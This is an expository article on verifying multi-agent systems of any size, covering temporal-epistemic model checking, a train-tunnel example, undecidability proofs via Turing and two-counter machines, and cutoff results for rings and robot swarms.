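# Verifying multi-agent systems with an unknown number of agents: what can and cannot be decided

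## What it means to verify a system of any size

Parameterised verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving a system correct however many parts it has. The parts are usually copies of one another, such as the robots in a swarm or the bidders in an auction. The designer writes the program that each copy runs but does not know how many copies there will be, because that depends on how many robots are bought or how many bidders take part. The number of copies is the parameter, and a proof has to cover every value of it.

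The question comes from the verification of hardware and communication protocols in the 1980s. A protocol that keeps the caches of a multiprocessor consistent should work for three caches and for three hundred. In 1986 Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen showed that no algorithm can settle all questions of this kind, and researchers have worked on special cases since. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the question to multi-agent systems, in which autonomous programs or machines interact. People who verify protocols mostly ask what happens over time. Designers of agents also want to ask what each agent knows when it acts, which the tools for protocols could not express.

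In the basic form of the problem the number of agents is unknown but fixed. Nobody joins or leaves once the system is running.

### Checking one finite system

Verifying a system of any size builds on model checking, a technique for systems of one known size. An engineer describes the system as a finite graph, whose nodes are the states the system can be in and whose arrows are its possible steps, and writes the requirement as a logical formula. A program called a model checker then determines whether the formula is true of the graph. Because the program accounts for every state the system can reach, a positive answer proves that the described system meets the requirement, which even a thousand successful test runs would not do.

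For agents, the graph usually comes from an *interpreted system*. *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2015) traces this model to several groups who developed it independently in the 1980s and 1990s. Each agent has a finite set of actions and a finite set of local states, which hold all the information the agent has access to. A protocol lists the actions the agent may perform in each local state. If it lists several, the model does not specify which one the agent performs. A transition function gives the agent's next local state. The system also includes an environment, which has the same components as an agent and represents something all the agents may interact with, such as a controller.

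A global state consists of one local state for each agent and one for the environment. The reachable global states are the initial one and all those that can be reached from it by steps the protocols allow. A path is an infinite sequence of reachable global states in which each state leads to the next by one such step.

In the original version, all agents act together at every tick of a common clock. *Partial order reductions for model checking temporal-epistemic logics over interleaved multi-agent systems* (Lomuscio, Penczek and Qu, 2010) uses a variant, the interleaved interpreted system, in which only one action happens at a time. All agents that have that action in their repertoires must perform it together, and it can't happen if any of their protocols forbids it at that moment. The other agents stay in the same state. Agents can communicate only through shared actions.

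Two global states look the same to an agent if its local state is identical in both. An agent *knows* a fact in a given global state if the fact holds in every reachable global state that looks the same to that agent. Knowledge in this sense depends on what the agent's local state rules out, given all that the system can do. It does not require reasoning, so even a thermostat could have it. Other definitions exist, such as those for agents that remember their whole past, but this is the usual one.

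### Trains, a tunnel and a controller

In a standard example, a number of trains run on circular tracks, one train per track, and all the tracks pass through a narrow tunnel with room for only one train. A controller operates the traffic lights. *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) presents the puzzle as a variant of classical mutual exclusion, the problem of keeping two processes from using one resource at once. In *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems* (2015), Kouvaros credits the version without clock times to van der Hoek and Wooldridge's *Tractable Multiagent Planning for Epistemic Goals*.

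Kouvaros and Lomuscio use the simplest form of the train example in *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems*. A train's local states are waiting (W), in the tunnel (T) and away (A), and it starts in W. The action *enter* takes it from W to T, *exit* from T to A, and *approach* from A back to W. The controller is either green (G) or red (R) and starts green. It shares *enter* and *exit* with the trains. *Enter* is possible only on green and turns the light red, while *exit* is possible only on red and turns it green. A train performs *approach* by itself.

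The designer writes only two descriptions, one of a train and one of the controller. The train's description is the *template*, which can be used to make any number of identical copies, and the controller is the *environment*. The *instance* S(n) is the system of n trains and the controller. We build it by numbering the copies and their actions, so that train 3 has the actions enter₃, exit₃ and approach₃, and by letting the controller take part in every *enter* and *exit* action.

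S(1) is a loop of three global states, each written with the train's state first and the controller's last. It goes from WG to TR by enter₁, from TR to AG by exit₁, and from AG back to WG by approach₁. S(2) has eight reachable global states.

| Global state (train 1, train 2, controller) | Possible actions |
|---|---|
| WWG (initial) | enter₁, enter₂ |
| TWR | exit₁ |
| WTR | exit₂ |
| AWG | approach₁, enter₂ |
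| WAG | enter₁, approach₂ |
| TAR | exit₁, approach₂ |
| ATR | approach₁, exit₂ |
| AAG | approach₁, approach₂ |

Three local states for each of the two trains and two for the controller give 18 combinations, ten of which never occur. These ten include both combinations with two trains in the tunnel, because the light is red once train 1 has entered, and enter₂ requires a green light.

If train 1 is in the tunnel, the global state must be TWR or TAR, and in both of them train 2 is somewhere else. So train 1 knows that train 2 is not in the tunnel, although it has no sensor and has received no message. If train 1 is waiting (W), the global state could be WWG, WTR or WAG (the trains in this model keep no record of the light), so train 1 doesn't know whether train 2 is in the tunnel. Lomuscio and Penczek list both of these facts about what a train knows among the properties one can verify of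 the two-train system.

### Formulas about time and knowledge

To put such properties to a model checker one needs a formal language. Write T₁ for "train 1 is in the tunnel", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then". K₁ in front of a statement means that train 1 knows it. The operators for time describe paths: X means "at the next step", G "always from now on", F "eventually", and φ U ψ that ψ comes true at some point and φ holds until then. In front of these goes either A, "on every path", or E, "on some path". So the formula

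AG(T₁ → K₁¬T₂)

reads: on every path, at every moment, if train 1 is in the tunnel then train 1 knows that train 2 is not. A formula that mixes the two kinds of operator is *temporal-epistemic*.

A model checker can settle it by labelling states, starting with the smallest parts of the formula and working outwards. In S(2), T₂ is true in WTR and ATR, so the other six states get the label ¬T₂. A state gets the label K₁¬T₂ if every state that looks the same to train 1 has the label ¬T₂. The three states with train 1 waiting fail because WTR is one of them, and the three with train 1 away fail because of ATR. TWR and TAR pass. These are the only states in which T₁ is true, so the implication holds in all eight states, and AG(T₁ → K₁¬T₂) holds at the start. The work grows in proportion to the length of the formula times the number of states and transitions, and the procedure always terminates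 on a finite graph.

Verifiers distinguish two broad kinds of property. A *safety* property means that something bad never happens, for example that two trains are never in the tunnel together, AG¬(T₁ ∧ T₂). If this were false, a finite stretch of some path would be enough to show it. A *liveness* property means that something good eventually happens, for example that a waiting train eventually gets into the tunnel, AG(W₁ → AF T₁). No finite stretch can refute this, because the train might still get in later, so a counterexample has to be an infinite path on which a waiting train never gets in.

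The train system has the safety property and lacks the liveness property. The controller may admit train 2 round after round while train 1 waits. (Strictly, the property fails even with one train, because the model allows everyone to stand still for ever. Rule that out, and S(1) has the property while S(2) still lacks it.)

In this example, the knowledge formula follows from safety. A train's local state includes whether it is in the tunnel, so if two trains are never inside together, the one inside knows that the other is out.

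### Leaving the number of agents open

A railway would want any train in the tunnel to know that no other train is in it. For S(2), this requirement takes two formulas joined by "and": AG(T₁ → K₁¬T₂) and AG(T₂ → K₂¬T₁). Each ordered pair of trains needs its own formula, so S(3) takes six, S(20) takes 380, and S(n) takes n(n − 1). No single ordinary formula works for every size, because it is finite and names finitely many trains, so one that covers trains 1 to 20 leaves out train 21.

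The remedy is to put variables where the numbers were. An *indexed formula* has variables for agents, and it must hold for every choice of distinct agents:

for all distinct i and j: AG(Tᵢ → Kᵢ¬Tⱼ).

On a particular instance, this is shorthand for a conjunction of formulas, two for S(2) and 380 for S(20), but the shorthand is the same for every instance. A statement about pairs is strong enough to express "no *other* train". If train i knows separately that each other train is outside, then each of these facts holds in every state that looks the same to train i, so their conjunction does too.

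The trains are identical and start in the same local state, so renumbering them turns every path of S(n) into another path of S(n) and leaves the initial state unchanged. One conjunct is therefore true exactly when all of them are, as Kouvaros proves for indexed formulas in general. A checker can test AG(T₁ → K₁¬T₂) on S(20) and skip the other 379 conjuncts. This shortens the formula, but it doesn't make S(20) smaller or establish whether the property holds in S(21).

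Indexed formulas can't express every property. Because the "for all" stands at the front, one can require something of each train or each pair of trains, but there is no direct way to require that at least one train eventually enters, or that half of them are waiting. The operator X causes a different problem. In an example Kouvaros repeats, processes pass a token around a ring, and the formula "whenever process 1 has the token, it will have it again in exactly five steps" is true only if the ring has five members. The formula in effect specifies the number of agents. Researchers usually leave X out because this kind of counting often makes the problem undecidable.

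### The problem, and why trying every size does not solve it

The *parameterised verification problem* is this. Given a template, an environment and an indexed formula φ with m variables, decide whether

for every n ≥ m, S(n) satisfies φ.

The lower limit is needed because the two variables stand for distinct agents, and S(1) has only one train. When a system has several templates, its size is a list of numbers, one for each template. For example, Kouvaros also models a tunnel with priority and ordinary trains, where the formula must hold for every sufficiently large number of each.

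In *Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems (technical report)*, Stan and Lin (2021) study the same question for agents who learn from truthful public announcements. Their examples include the muddy children puzzle, in which each child can see mud on the others' foreheads but not on their own. The question there is whether every child eventually finds out whether they are muddy, however many children there are.

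A model checker can handle any single instance, so we can check S(2), S(3), S(4), and so on. This will eventually find a failure if there is one, but if the formula holds at every size, it never finishes, because there is always a larger system to check. The successes alone don't rule out that adding one more agent makes the formula false. In the train system, for example, AG((Wᵢ ∧ Wⱼ) → EX Tᵢ) means that whenever trains i and j are both waiting, train i can enter the tunnel at the next step. This is true in S(2), where no other train could be in the tunnel, but false in S(3), where the third train might be.

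Researchers used the model checker Uppaal to prove a railway controller safe for up to six trains, but their proof does not cover seven. *Horn Clauses for Communicating Timed Systems* (2014) later modeled a similar controller with infinitely many trains to cover every finite number.

In practice, a computer can check this system only up to a certain number of trains, and a faster machine would raise that limit but not remove it. When the light is green, each of the n trains is either waiting or away, which gives 2ⁿ global states. When it is red, one of the n trains is in the tunnel and each of the others is waiting or away, which gives another n × 2ⁿ⁻¹. The total is 8 states for two trains, about 11.5 million for twenty and about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ for sixty. Kouvaros and Lomuscio ran MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems, on these instances. It took 3 seconds for twenty trains, 128 seconds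 for forty and 1,317 seconds for sixty, and it gave no answer for eighty within an hour.

A "yes" can still be proved, and for the tunnel a short argument is enough. At the start, the light is green and the tunnel is empty. A train can enter only on green, and entering turns the light red. No other train can enter until that one leaves and the light turns green again. So there is never more than one train in the tunnel, and the argument doesn't depend on n. The hard part is getting a machine to find such an argument for any given template, environment and formula.

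A problem is *decidable* if some algorithm always halts with the correct yes-or-no answer, and *undecidable* otherwise. The failure of the size-by-size search doesn't by itself make the parameterised problem undecidable, because another method might work. For example, an algorithm might use the template to calculate a cutoff, which is a size beyond which no further checking is needed. Such methods exist for some classes of system, but Apt and Kozen's result shows that no method can decide the problem in general.

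The remaining methods do only part of the job. A procedure is *sound* if its answers are right, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer. The size-by-size search is sound but incomplete, because any failure it reports is real but it never answers "yes". A program that prints "yes" for every input is complete but not sound. No procedure for an undecidable problem can be both. Kouvaros's *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* describes two alternatives, which are to accept a procedure that sometimes gives no answer, or to restrict the systems or the formulas until a sound and complete procedure exists. Some older methods for protocols instead rely on a person to guide the proof.

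## Why no algorithm answers the general question

To show that no algorithm solves the parameterised verification problem, it is enough to show that such an algorithm would also solve a problem known to be unsolvable. The usual choice is the halting problem, which concerns Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, with a finite table of rules and an endless tape of cells that it reads and rewrites one at a time. The halting problem is to work out, from a machine's table of rules, whether it eventually stops or runs for ever.

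No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts, by an argument that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose an algorithm could always determine whether a program halts when it receives its own text as input. Then we could write a program D that applies the algorithm to whatever text it receives, runs for ever if the answer is "halts", and stops if the answer is "runs for ever". When D receives its own text, it does the opposite of what the algorithm answered. This contradicts the assumption that the algorithm is always right, so no such algorithm exists. Starting all machines on a blank tape doesn't make the problem any easier, because a machine can begin by writing its own input.

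### One program for each number of steps

Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, carried this limit over to verification. Their argument has four premises.

1. No algorithm decides, for every Turing machine M, whether M halts.
2. From the rules of M one can write, for each number n, a finite program P(n) that runs M for n steps and then stops.
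3. P(n) satisfies the formula "at every moment, M has not halted" exactly when M does not halt within n steps.
4. M never halts exactly when there is no n for which it halts within n steps.

So the programs P(1), P(2), P(3) and so on all satisfy the formula exactly when M never halts. An algorithm that could decide whether the whole family satisfies the formula would therefore decide the halting problem, which premise 1 rules out.

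Checking P(n) for any single n is trivial, so all of the difficulty comes from having to cover every n. In n steps M can visit at most n + 1 cells of its tape, and since M is deterministic, the graph of P(n) is a single line of at most n + 1 states, which a model checker can simply follow.

The proof is short. In *Two three pages papers* (2012), Apt recalled that the article was three pages long and had 275 citations by then, which he believed was the best ratio of citations to pages either author had achieved.

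The proof also has a weakness for anyone interested in robots or trains, because it doesn't require P(6) to be built from six copies of one template, as S(6) is. The number n appears inside P(n) as the step at which the program stops, so P(5) and P(6) are different programs. One could reasonably suspect that the problem becomes solvable once all the agents have to run the same program.

### Identical machines in a ring

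Ichiro Suzuki showed in 1988, in *Proving properties of a ring of finite-state machines*, that no algorithm answers the general question. His systems are rings with a varying number of machines, each of which communicates with the next. Ebnenasir and Klinkhamer (2019), in *On the Verification of Livelock-Freedom and Self-Stabilization on Parameterized Rings*, point out that one machine in these rings, M₀, differs from the others and starts the computation. The ring therefore resembles an instance S(n), with M₀ as the environment and the other machines as copies of a template.

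A ring might be enough because each machine can hold one cell of a Turing machine's tape. A ring of n machines then has room for any computation that needs at most n cells, and a computation that needs more gets stuck. Apt and Kozen's programs contain n and use it to limit the number of steps. In a ring, the number of machines limits the memory instead, so no machine's program has to mention n.

Later proofs use simpler systems. Emerson and Namjoshi proved that the problem stays undecidable even if the machines only pass round a token that can take two values. *Verifying Livelock Freedom on Parameterized Rings* (Klinkhamer and Ebnenasir, 2013) removes the special machine. Every process in its rings follows the same deterministic rules and, after acting, cannot act again until its neighbour has acted. Even then, it is undecidable whether a ring of some size can keep running for ever.

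Klinkhamer and Ebnenasir use a puzzle about square tiles with coloured edges. In their rings of processes, an action lets a process change its value from b to c if its predecessor has the value a. The corresponding tile has colour a on its left edge, b on top, and c on the other two edges. They prove that some ring can run for ever exactly when copies of the tiles can cover the plane in a repeating pattern, with matching colours wherever two tiles meet. No algorithm can decide, for every set of tiles, whether such a pattern exists. However, their processes follow identical rules but may start with different values, whereas all the agents in S(n) start in the same state.

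### Counting with agents

The agents in Kouvaros's asynchronous model, in which one action happens at a time, have no neighbours and no order, so they can't serve as the cells of a tape. But the count of agents in a given state can represent a number, so a machine that stores numbers is more convenient here than one that uses a tape.

A two-counter machine has a finite program and two counters, A and B, each holding a whole number from 0 upwards. Each line of the program either adds 1 to a counter and goes to another line, or tests a counter, going to one line if the counter is 0 and otherwise subtracting 1 and going to another line. Dudenhefner, in *Certified Decision Procedures for Two-Counter Machines*, credits Marvin Minsky with pioneering these machines in the 1960s and describes them as a universal model of computation, meaning they can compute whatever a Turing machine can. So no algorithm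 decides whether a two-counter machine halts when it starts with both counters at 0. Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013) say in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* that undecidability proofs in the area typically start from this halting problem.

Two counters are enough to simulate a Turing machine. The symbols to the left of the machine's head form one binary number, and those to its right form another. Moving the head then amounts to doubling one number and halving the other, using a third number as working space. One counter can store all three numbers, x, y and z, as 2ˣ × 3ʸ × 5ᶻ. For example, x = 2, y = 1 and z = 0 give 12. Adding 1 to y means multiplying by 3, which gives 36, and x is 0 exactly when the result is odd. The second counter holds intermediate results during the multiplications. The stored value can become very large (about 590 trillion when x, y and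 z are all 10), but the proof requires only that it be finite.

Each agent is in one of four states. State 0 is the reserve. The numbers of agents in states A and B are the values of counters A and B. An agent in state H means that the machine has halted. All agents start in state 0, so both counters start at 0.

| Agent's state | Actions it can perform, and where they lead |
|---|---|
| 0 | addA (to A), addB (to B), zeroA (stays), zeroB (stays), halt (to H) |
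| A | subA (to 0), zeroB (stays), halt (to H) |
| B | subB (to 0), zeroA (stays), halt (to H) |
| H | none |

One agent performs addA, addB, subA or subB together with the environment, while the other agents stay in their current states. All the agents and the environment must perform zeroA, zeroB and halt together. An agent in state A can't perform zeroA, so a single agent in A blocks it for everyone. A step like this, which is possible only when no agent is in a given state, is called a *zero test*.

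The environment's states are the lines of the program. On a line that adds 1 to A, the environment permits only addA, which leads to the line the program runs next. On a line that tests A, it permits zeroA, which leads to the line for "A is 0", and subA, which leads to the line for "A is not 0". Lines for B work the same way. On the halting line, the environment permits only halt.

Kouvaros's definitions allow all of this. They include actions that one agent shares with the environment and actions that everyone shares, with the usual rule that any participant can block a shared action. His propositions describe only the agents' states, not the environment's, so a formula can't mention the program line directly. This is why the agents need the state H. The model always allows standing still, which does no harm because it never brings an agent into H.

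Take a program of three lines, with line 4 as the halting line:

1. Add 1 to A and go to line 2.
2. Add 1 to B and go to line 3.
3. If A is 0, go to line 4. Otherwise subtract 1 from A and go to line 3.

With two agents, the run goes as follows, up to swapping the agents and standing still.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Program line | Counters A, B | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | addA by agent 1 |
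| A | 0 | 2 | 1, 0 | addB by agent 2 |
| A | B | 3 | 1, 1 | subA by agent 1 |
| 0 | B | 3 | 0, 1 | zeroA by both |
| 0 | B | 4 | 0, 1 | halt by both |
| H | H | 4 | – | none |

The environment is on line 3 twice. The first time, agent 1 is in A, which blocks zeroA, so the system can only continue with subA. The second time, agent 1 is in 0 and agent 2 is in B. Both states allow zeroA, and no agent can perform subA because none is in A. The system therefore cannot take the wrong branch at any point.

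With one agent, the system gets stuck and never reaches the halting line. After addA, the only agent is in A, but line 2 requires an agent in 0 to move to B. With three or more agents, the run proceeds as it does with two, and the extra agents stay in 0 until the last step.

The formula to check is

for all i: AG ¬Hᵢ,

which means that no agent ever enters H. S(1) satisfies it. S(2) and all larger instances do not.

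The same reasoning works for any program. If the machine halts, it does so after finitely many steps, so the sum of its counters never exceeds some number m. Every instance with at least m agents (and at least one) can follow the whole computation and bring its agents into H. If the machine never halts, no instance can reach H, because each action copies one step of the machine exactly. An instance may run out of agents and stall, but it can't reach a line that the machine never reaches. The formula therefore holds for every n exactly when the machine never halts, so an algorithm for the parameterised verification problem would decide whether two-counter machines halt.

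The agent template and the formula are the same for every program, and only the environment changes. Four-state agents that all run one fixed template are therefore enough to make the general problem undecidable, so the suspicion about Apt and Kozen's proof is unfounded here too. The formula is a simple safety property about one agent at a time. It doesn't use the operator X or mention knowledge, so leaving those out of the language does not make the general problem decidable.

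### What the construction relies on

The construction uses a controller that stores the program line, actions that move exactly one agent in step with the controller, and a zero test, and it fails if any one of these is missing.

Without a zero test, the controller can take the branch for "A is 0" even while agents are in A. For example, a program might add 1 to A on line 1, and on line 2 halt if A is 0 or else subtract 1 and go back to line 1. This program never halts, because A is always 1 when it reaches line 2. A controller without a zero test could take the wrong branch there and halt. The instance would then violate the formula even though the machine runs forever, so the equivalence on which the proof depends would fail. A broadcast cannot replace the zero test, because every agent has to accept it whatever state the agent is in, so no agent can block it.

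If no action can move just one agent, the agents can no longer be used as counters. In the extreme case, all agents take part in every action. They start in the same state, and each action has only one possible outcome for a given state, so they are always in the same state. However many agents there are, they behave like a single agent, which has finitely many states and so can't store an unbounded number.

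Without a controller, a single agent can still move, but no other component detects the move. Kouvaros and Lomuscio study such a model, which has no separate environment and in which each action belongs either to one agent or to all agents together. A single agent can still block a joint action. However, where the program requires one agent to go from 0 to A, three agents could go one after another, because the move affects only the agent that makes it. Kouvaros and Lomuscio established a cutoff for this model and a language without X.

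The three features explain why one particular proof works, but they do not mark where undecidability begins, since many undecidable systems lack one of them. Klinkhamer and Ebnenasir's rings, for example, have no controller. Aminof and colleagues study token-passing systems with no joint action of all processes. They find that the problem is undecidable in a two-way ring even if the token carries no message, provided that a process can choose both the direction in which it sends the token and the direction from which it accepts it. In these systems the arrangement of the processes serves the purpose that the counters and the zero test serve in the construction above.

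The three features do not make a system hard to verify, either. The basic train tunnel has a controller and moves one train at a time in step with it, but has no action that all trains share. Kouvaros's version with priority and ordinary trains adds one. When the controller hands the tunnel over to the ordinary trains, all the trains must take part, and a priority train can take part only while it is away. The handover is therefore possible only if no priority train is waiting or in the tunnel, so it acts as a zero test. This test is the natural way to give some trains priority, not something added to simulate a computer, and Kouvaros still verifies the system.

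### Violations can be found, correctness cannot always be confirmed

The size-by-size search eventually finds every violation, so an algorithm can confirm every "no". This means that no algorithm can confirm every "yes". Suppose one could, halting with "yes" exactly when the formula holds at all sizes. We could then run it alongside the search, alternating a few steps of each. One of the two would always finish, so together they would decide the problem, which is impossible.

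Klinkhamer and Ebnenasir credit Apt and Kozen with showing that verifying formulas about the paths of parameterised systems is among the hardest problems in the class logicians call Π⁰₁. Confirming that a system is correct at every size is therefore, in general, exactly as hard as confirming that a program never halts.

Searching up to a large limit and then stopping does not settle the general question, as the construction with counters shows. Three lines of program double a number: while A is not 0, subtract 1 from A and add 1 to B twice. Three more lines double it again while moving it from B back to A. A program that puts 1 into A, doubles it thirty times in this way and halts takes an environment with 92 states, including one for the halting line. The computation needs 2³⁰ agents, or 1,073,741,824, so the formula holds in each of the first billion instances even though it is false in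 general.

The smallest failure can be far larger for longer programs, and no computable function of program length gives a safe limit on the number of agents to check. If one did, we could calculate the limit, check every instance up to it, and know whether the machine halts. Any one system and formula does have a safe limit, namely the size of the smallest failure, or any size if there is no failure. But no general method can calculate it. Aminof and colleagues describe certain families of communication graphs where each number of agent variables has a cutoff that works for every process template. The problem is still undecidable when formulas may have any number of variables, because no algorithm computes the cutoff from that number.

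Finding violations can be fast. Ebnenasir and Klinkhamer wrote a program, Prop, that looks for rings that can run for ever. Instead of exploring the states of larger and larger rings, it searches for sequences of actions that can follow one another round a ring and repeat, then constructs a ring in which they do. On an ordinary laptop it found such behaviour in rings of several hundred processes in a fraction of a second. But no search of this kind can establish, for every protocol without such a ring, that no such ring exists.

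### What undecidability leaves open

Undecidability means that no algorithm can answer every question in an infinite collection, but it doesn't make any single question unanswerable. For example, if line 3 of the three-line program goes to line 1 instead of line 4 when A is 0, counter B grows by 1 in every round. S(n) then stalls after 4n − 3 actions (77 for n = 20), when all n agents are in A or B and the program requires another agent. Reading the program is enough to show that the formula holds at every size, because no line leads to line 4.

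Other cases are much harder. A two-counter machine can search through all positive whole numbers x, y and z and all exponents k greater than 2 for a solution of xᵏ + yᵏ = zᵏ, and halt if it finds one. If the environment runs this program, the claim that no agent ever enters H, however many agents there are, is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove the theorem, and Andrew Wiles completed the proof in 1994. A verification tool that handled every environment would have to settle questions this hard.

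No fixed, sound set of proof rules can prove every correct system correct either. If one could, a computer could go through all possible proofs in order of length while also checking the system's instances one by one for errors. It would always find either a proof or a faulty instance, and so would answer the general question, which no algorithm can do. Adding a sound rule to handle a system that the method misses still leaves other correct systems that it can't prove correct.

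These gaps needn't affect the systems that engineers build. Kouvaros lists several well-known algorithms that incomplete methods have verified, including Szymanski's mutual exclusion algorithm, Lamport's bakery algorithm (in which processes take numbered tickets and wait their turn), a protocol for the dining philosophers problem and several protocols for keeping caches consistent.

Some classes of system are also too limited to run an arbitrary program, and for some of these an algorithm can answer every question. Small differences between systems can affect decidability. For example, verification is undecidable for rings whose token has two values, but if the token carries no value and travels in one direction, checking a few small rings is enough for formulas without X.

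## When small systems settle the matter for all sizes

A *cutoff* for a formula is a number of agents c such that, if the formula holds in every system with up to c agents, it also holds in every larger one. A few runs of an ordinary model checker are then enough to decide whether the formula holds for all sizes. For some classes of system, a cutoff of 2 is enough.

### What makes a cutoff useful

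Researchers use "cutoff" in two senses. Emerson and Kahlon (2000), in *Reducing Model Checking of the Many to the Few*, use it in the sense above. Außerlechner, Jacobs and Khalimov (2015), in *Tight Cutoffs for Guarded Protocols with Fairness*, use a stricter sense, in which the formula must have the same truth value in S(c) and every larger system. Suppose a formula is false in S(1) to S(4) and true from S(5) on. In the first sense 1 is a cutoff, because S(1) shows that the formula doesn't hold at every size. In the second sense the smallest cutoff is 5.

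In the second sense, there may be no cutoff. Suppose the environment moves agents one at a time from state 0 to state A and tracks whether it has moved an even or odd number. A joint action takes all agents to state H, but only if they are all in A and the number moved is even. Some agent can then reach H exactly when the number of agents, n, is even, so the truth of AG¬Hᵢ keeps alternating as n increases.

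From here on, *cutoff* has the first sense. Each pair of a template and a formula then has a cutoff c (the safe limit of the previous section), but finding it may require already knowing the answer to the verification question. The useful results therefore cover a whole class of systems and give a rule for calculating c from something easy to read off, such as the number of variables in the formula or states in the template.

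Even if a cutoff exists for each number k of variables, an algorithm must also be able to compute it from k. Aminof and colleagues give a family of networks for which no algorithm can do this. The verification problem for that family is undecidable even for one fixed process template, although an algorithm can decide which networks belong to the family.

### Agents with no controller

Kouvaros and Lomuscio proved one of the simplest cutoff results for their model with no environment, in which agents act either alone or all together. An agent's next state depends only on its present state and the action, and an agent can always stay in its present state. The formulas leave out X and E and apply "not" only to basic facts, so they can require that an agent knows something, but not that it lacks that knowledge.

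For these formulas the cutoff is the number of variables. A formula about pairs, for example, has a cutoff of 2. Because the agents are interchangeable, we can substitute agents 1 and 2 for its variables and compare S(2) with S(n) for any larger n. Agents 3 to n are surplus, since they don't appear in the formula.

The first half of the proof turns any path of S(n) into a path of S(2) by deleting every agent except 1 and 2 from each state. Where a deleted agent acted alone, agents 1 and 2 now stand still. Where agent 1 or 2 acted alone, it can do the same in S(2), because no other agent influenced the move. Where all n agents acted together, agents 1 and 2 were both ready for the action, so they can perform it without the others. Agents 1 and 2 therefore go through exactly the same states on the new path as on the old one. It follows that if S(2) meets a requirement on these two agents along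 all paths, S(n) meets it too.

The second half starts with a path of S(2) and extends it to include the surplus agents, 3 to n. Kouvaros and Lomuscio have these agents copy agent 1, because if they stayed in their initial state they might block a joint action. Whenever agent 1 acts alone, agents 3 to n perform their own versions of the action, one after another, before anything else happens. When agent 2 acts alone, they do nothing. They are therefore in the same state as agent 1 at every joint action, and are ready for it whenever agent 1 is.

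For example, suppose that in S(2) agent 1 performs *a*, agent 2 performs *b*, and then both perform the joint action *c*. In S(4), agents 1, 3 and 4 perform *a* in turn, agent 2 performs *b*, and all four perform *c*. Agents 1 and 2 go through the same states as in S(2), but some last longer, which makes no difference to a formula without X.

Formulas about knowledge need one more check, because K₁φ holds only if φ is true in every reachable state that looks the same to agent 1 as the current one. Deleting every agent except 1 and 2 turns any reachable state of S(n) into a reachable state of S(2), and adding copies of agent 1 turns any reachable state of S(2) into a reachable state of S(n). Neither change affects agent 1's state, so agent 1 can rule out the same states of agent 2 in both systems.

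The first half alone establishes the cutoff, since "for every n" includes n = 2. The second half adds that the formula has the same truth value at every size, so adding agents in this class never changes whether the system has a property that the language can express. Verification therefore takes very little computation, but this also shows how little the agents affect one another.

The argument fails when the system has a controller. In the train tunnel, train 3 can't copy train 1 by entering straight after it, because the light is red. And once we rule out standing still for ever, the requirement that a waiting train eventually gets in holds in S(1) but, as we saw, not in S(2). Checking S(1) is therefore not enough even for this formula with one variable, and systems with an environment need other methods.

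### Two robots instead of ninety

Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied the result to robots, each moving along its own straight track with positions 0 to 7. A robot should stop in the goal region, positions 2 to 4, and never at 0 or 1. Its sensor may be off by one, and it halts as soon as the sensor shows 3 or more. The model has no environment, so moving forward is an action of the robot itself. This action has three versions, in which the sensor reading is correct, too high or too low. A joint action after each round ensures that no robot moves again until every robot still running has moved.

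They checked four formulas, writing g for "in the goal region", r for "at position 0 or 1" and h for "halted".

| Formula | Meaning | Instance checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG(gᵢ → AG gᵢ) | A robot in the goal region never leaves it | S(1) | holds |
| AG(rᵢ → ¬hᵢ) | A robot never halts at 0 or 1 | S(1) | holds |
| AG(hᵢ → Kᵢgⱼ) | A halted robot knows that any other robot is in the goal region | S(2) | holds |
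| AG(hᵢ → Kᵢhⱼ) | A halted robot knows that any other robot has halted | S(2) | fails |

A robot can halt no earlier than position 2, and only if its sensor reads one too high there. By then the joint action has brought every other robot to position 2 as well, and none can get past position 4, where the sensor reads at least 3. A halted robot therefore knows that the others are at positions 2 to 4. But another robot at position 2 may have a reading of 2 and still be running, so the fourth formula fails.

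With the number of robots fixed, MCMAS took 18 seconds to check the third formula for thirty robots (about 1.3 × 10²⁷ states) and 868 seconds for sixty (about 3.6 × 10⁵⁷ states). For ninety, it had not finished building the model after an hour. MCMAS-P, an extended version of MCMAS, counts the variables in the formula and builds an instance with that many robots. Here it needed only two robots, whose system has 201 states, and it settled the formula for every number of robots in under 0.1 seconds.

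### How "next" counts agents

The formula about a token returning in exactly five steps used X to fix the size of a ring. A formula can also use X to count agents that have no neighbours. In a template with states 0, A and B, let each agent move from 0 to A alone, and all agents move from A to B together. With n agents, n separate steps must come before the joint one, so agent 1 can't be in B before step n + 1. The formula EXXXXX B₁, which means that agent 1 can be in B after exactly five steps, is therefore true for one to four agents and false for five or more. A formula with a hundred X's first fails at a hundred agents, so the number of variables no longer determines a cutoff. Without X we can still write EF B₁, which means that agent 1 can eventually be in B, but this is true at every size.

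*Parameterized model checking of rendezvous systems* (Aminof, Kotek and colleagues, 2017) gives a more practical reason for leaving X out. Time in these models advances one step whenever any agent moves, so X in a formula about one agent refers to moves that other agents make on their own. A requirement on that agent should usually not depend on those moves.

The effect of allowing X varies from class to class. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's language has no E, and deleting the surplus agents from a larger system matches it to S(2) step for step, so checking S(2) would still settle formulas about pairs if X were added. Only the guarantee that all sizes agree would be lost. In other classes, including one of the guarded systems below, adding X makes a problem undecidable even though it has a tiny cutoff without X.

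### Passing a token

In 1995 Emerson and Namjoshi found cutoffs for rings in which processes pass a token in one direction. At each step, either one process changes its own state or the process with the token hands it to the next. The token carries no value, but holding it might, for example, let a process use a shared printer.

The cutoff is 2 for formulas that require something of every process, and 4 for formulas about every pair. Checking rings of up to four processes is therefore enough to show that no two processes ever print at once. Aminof and colleagues extended this to formulas about any k processes, with a cutoff of 2k, considering only runs in which the token visits every process infinitely often.

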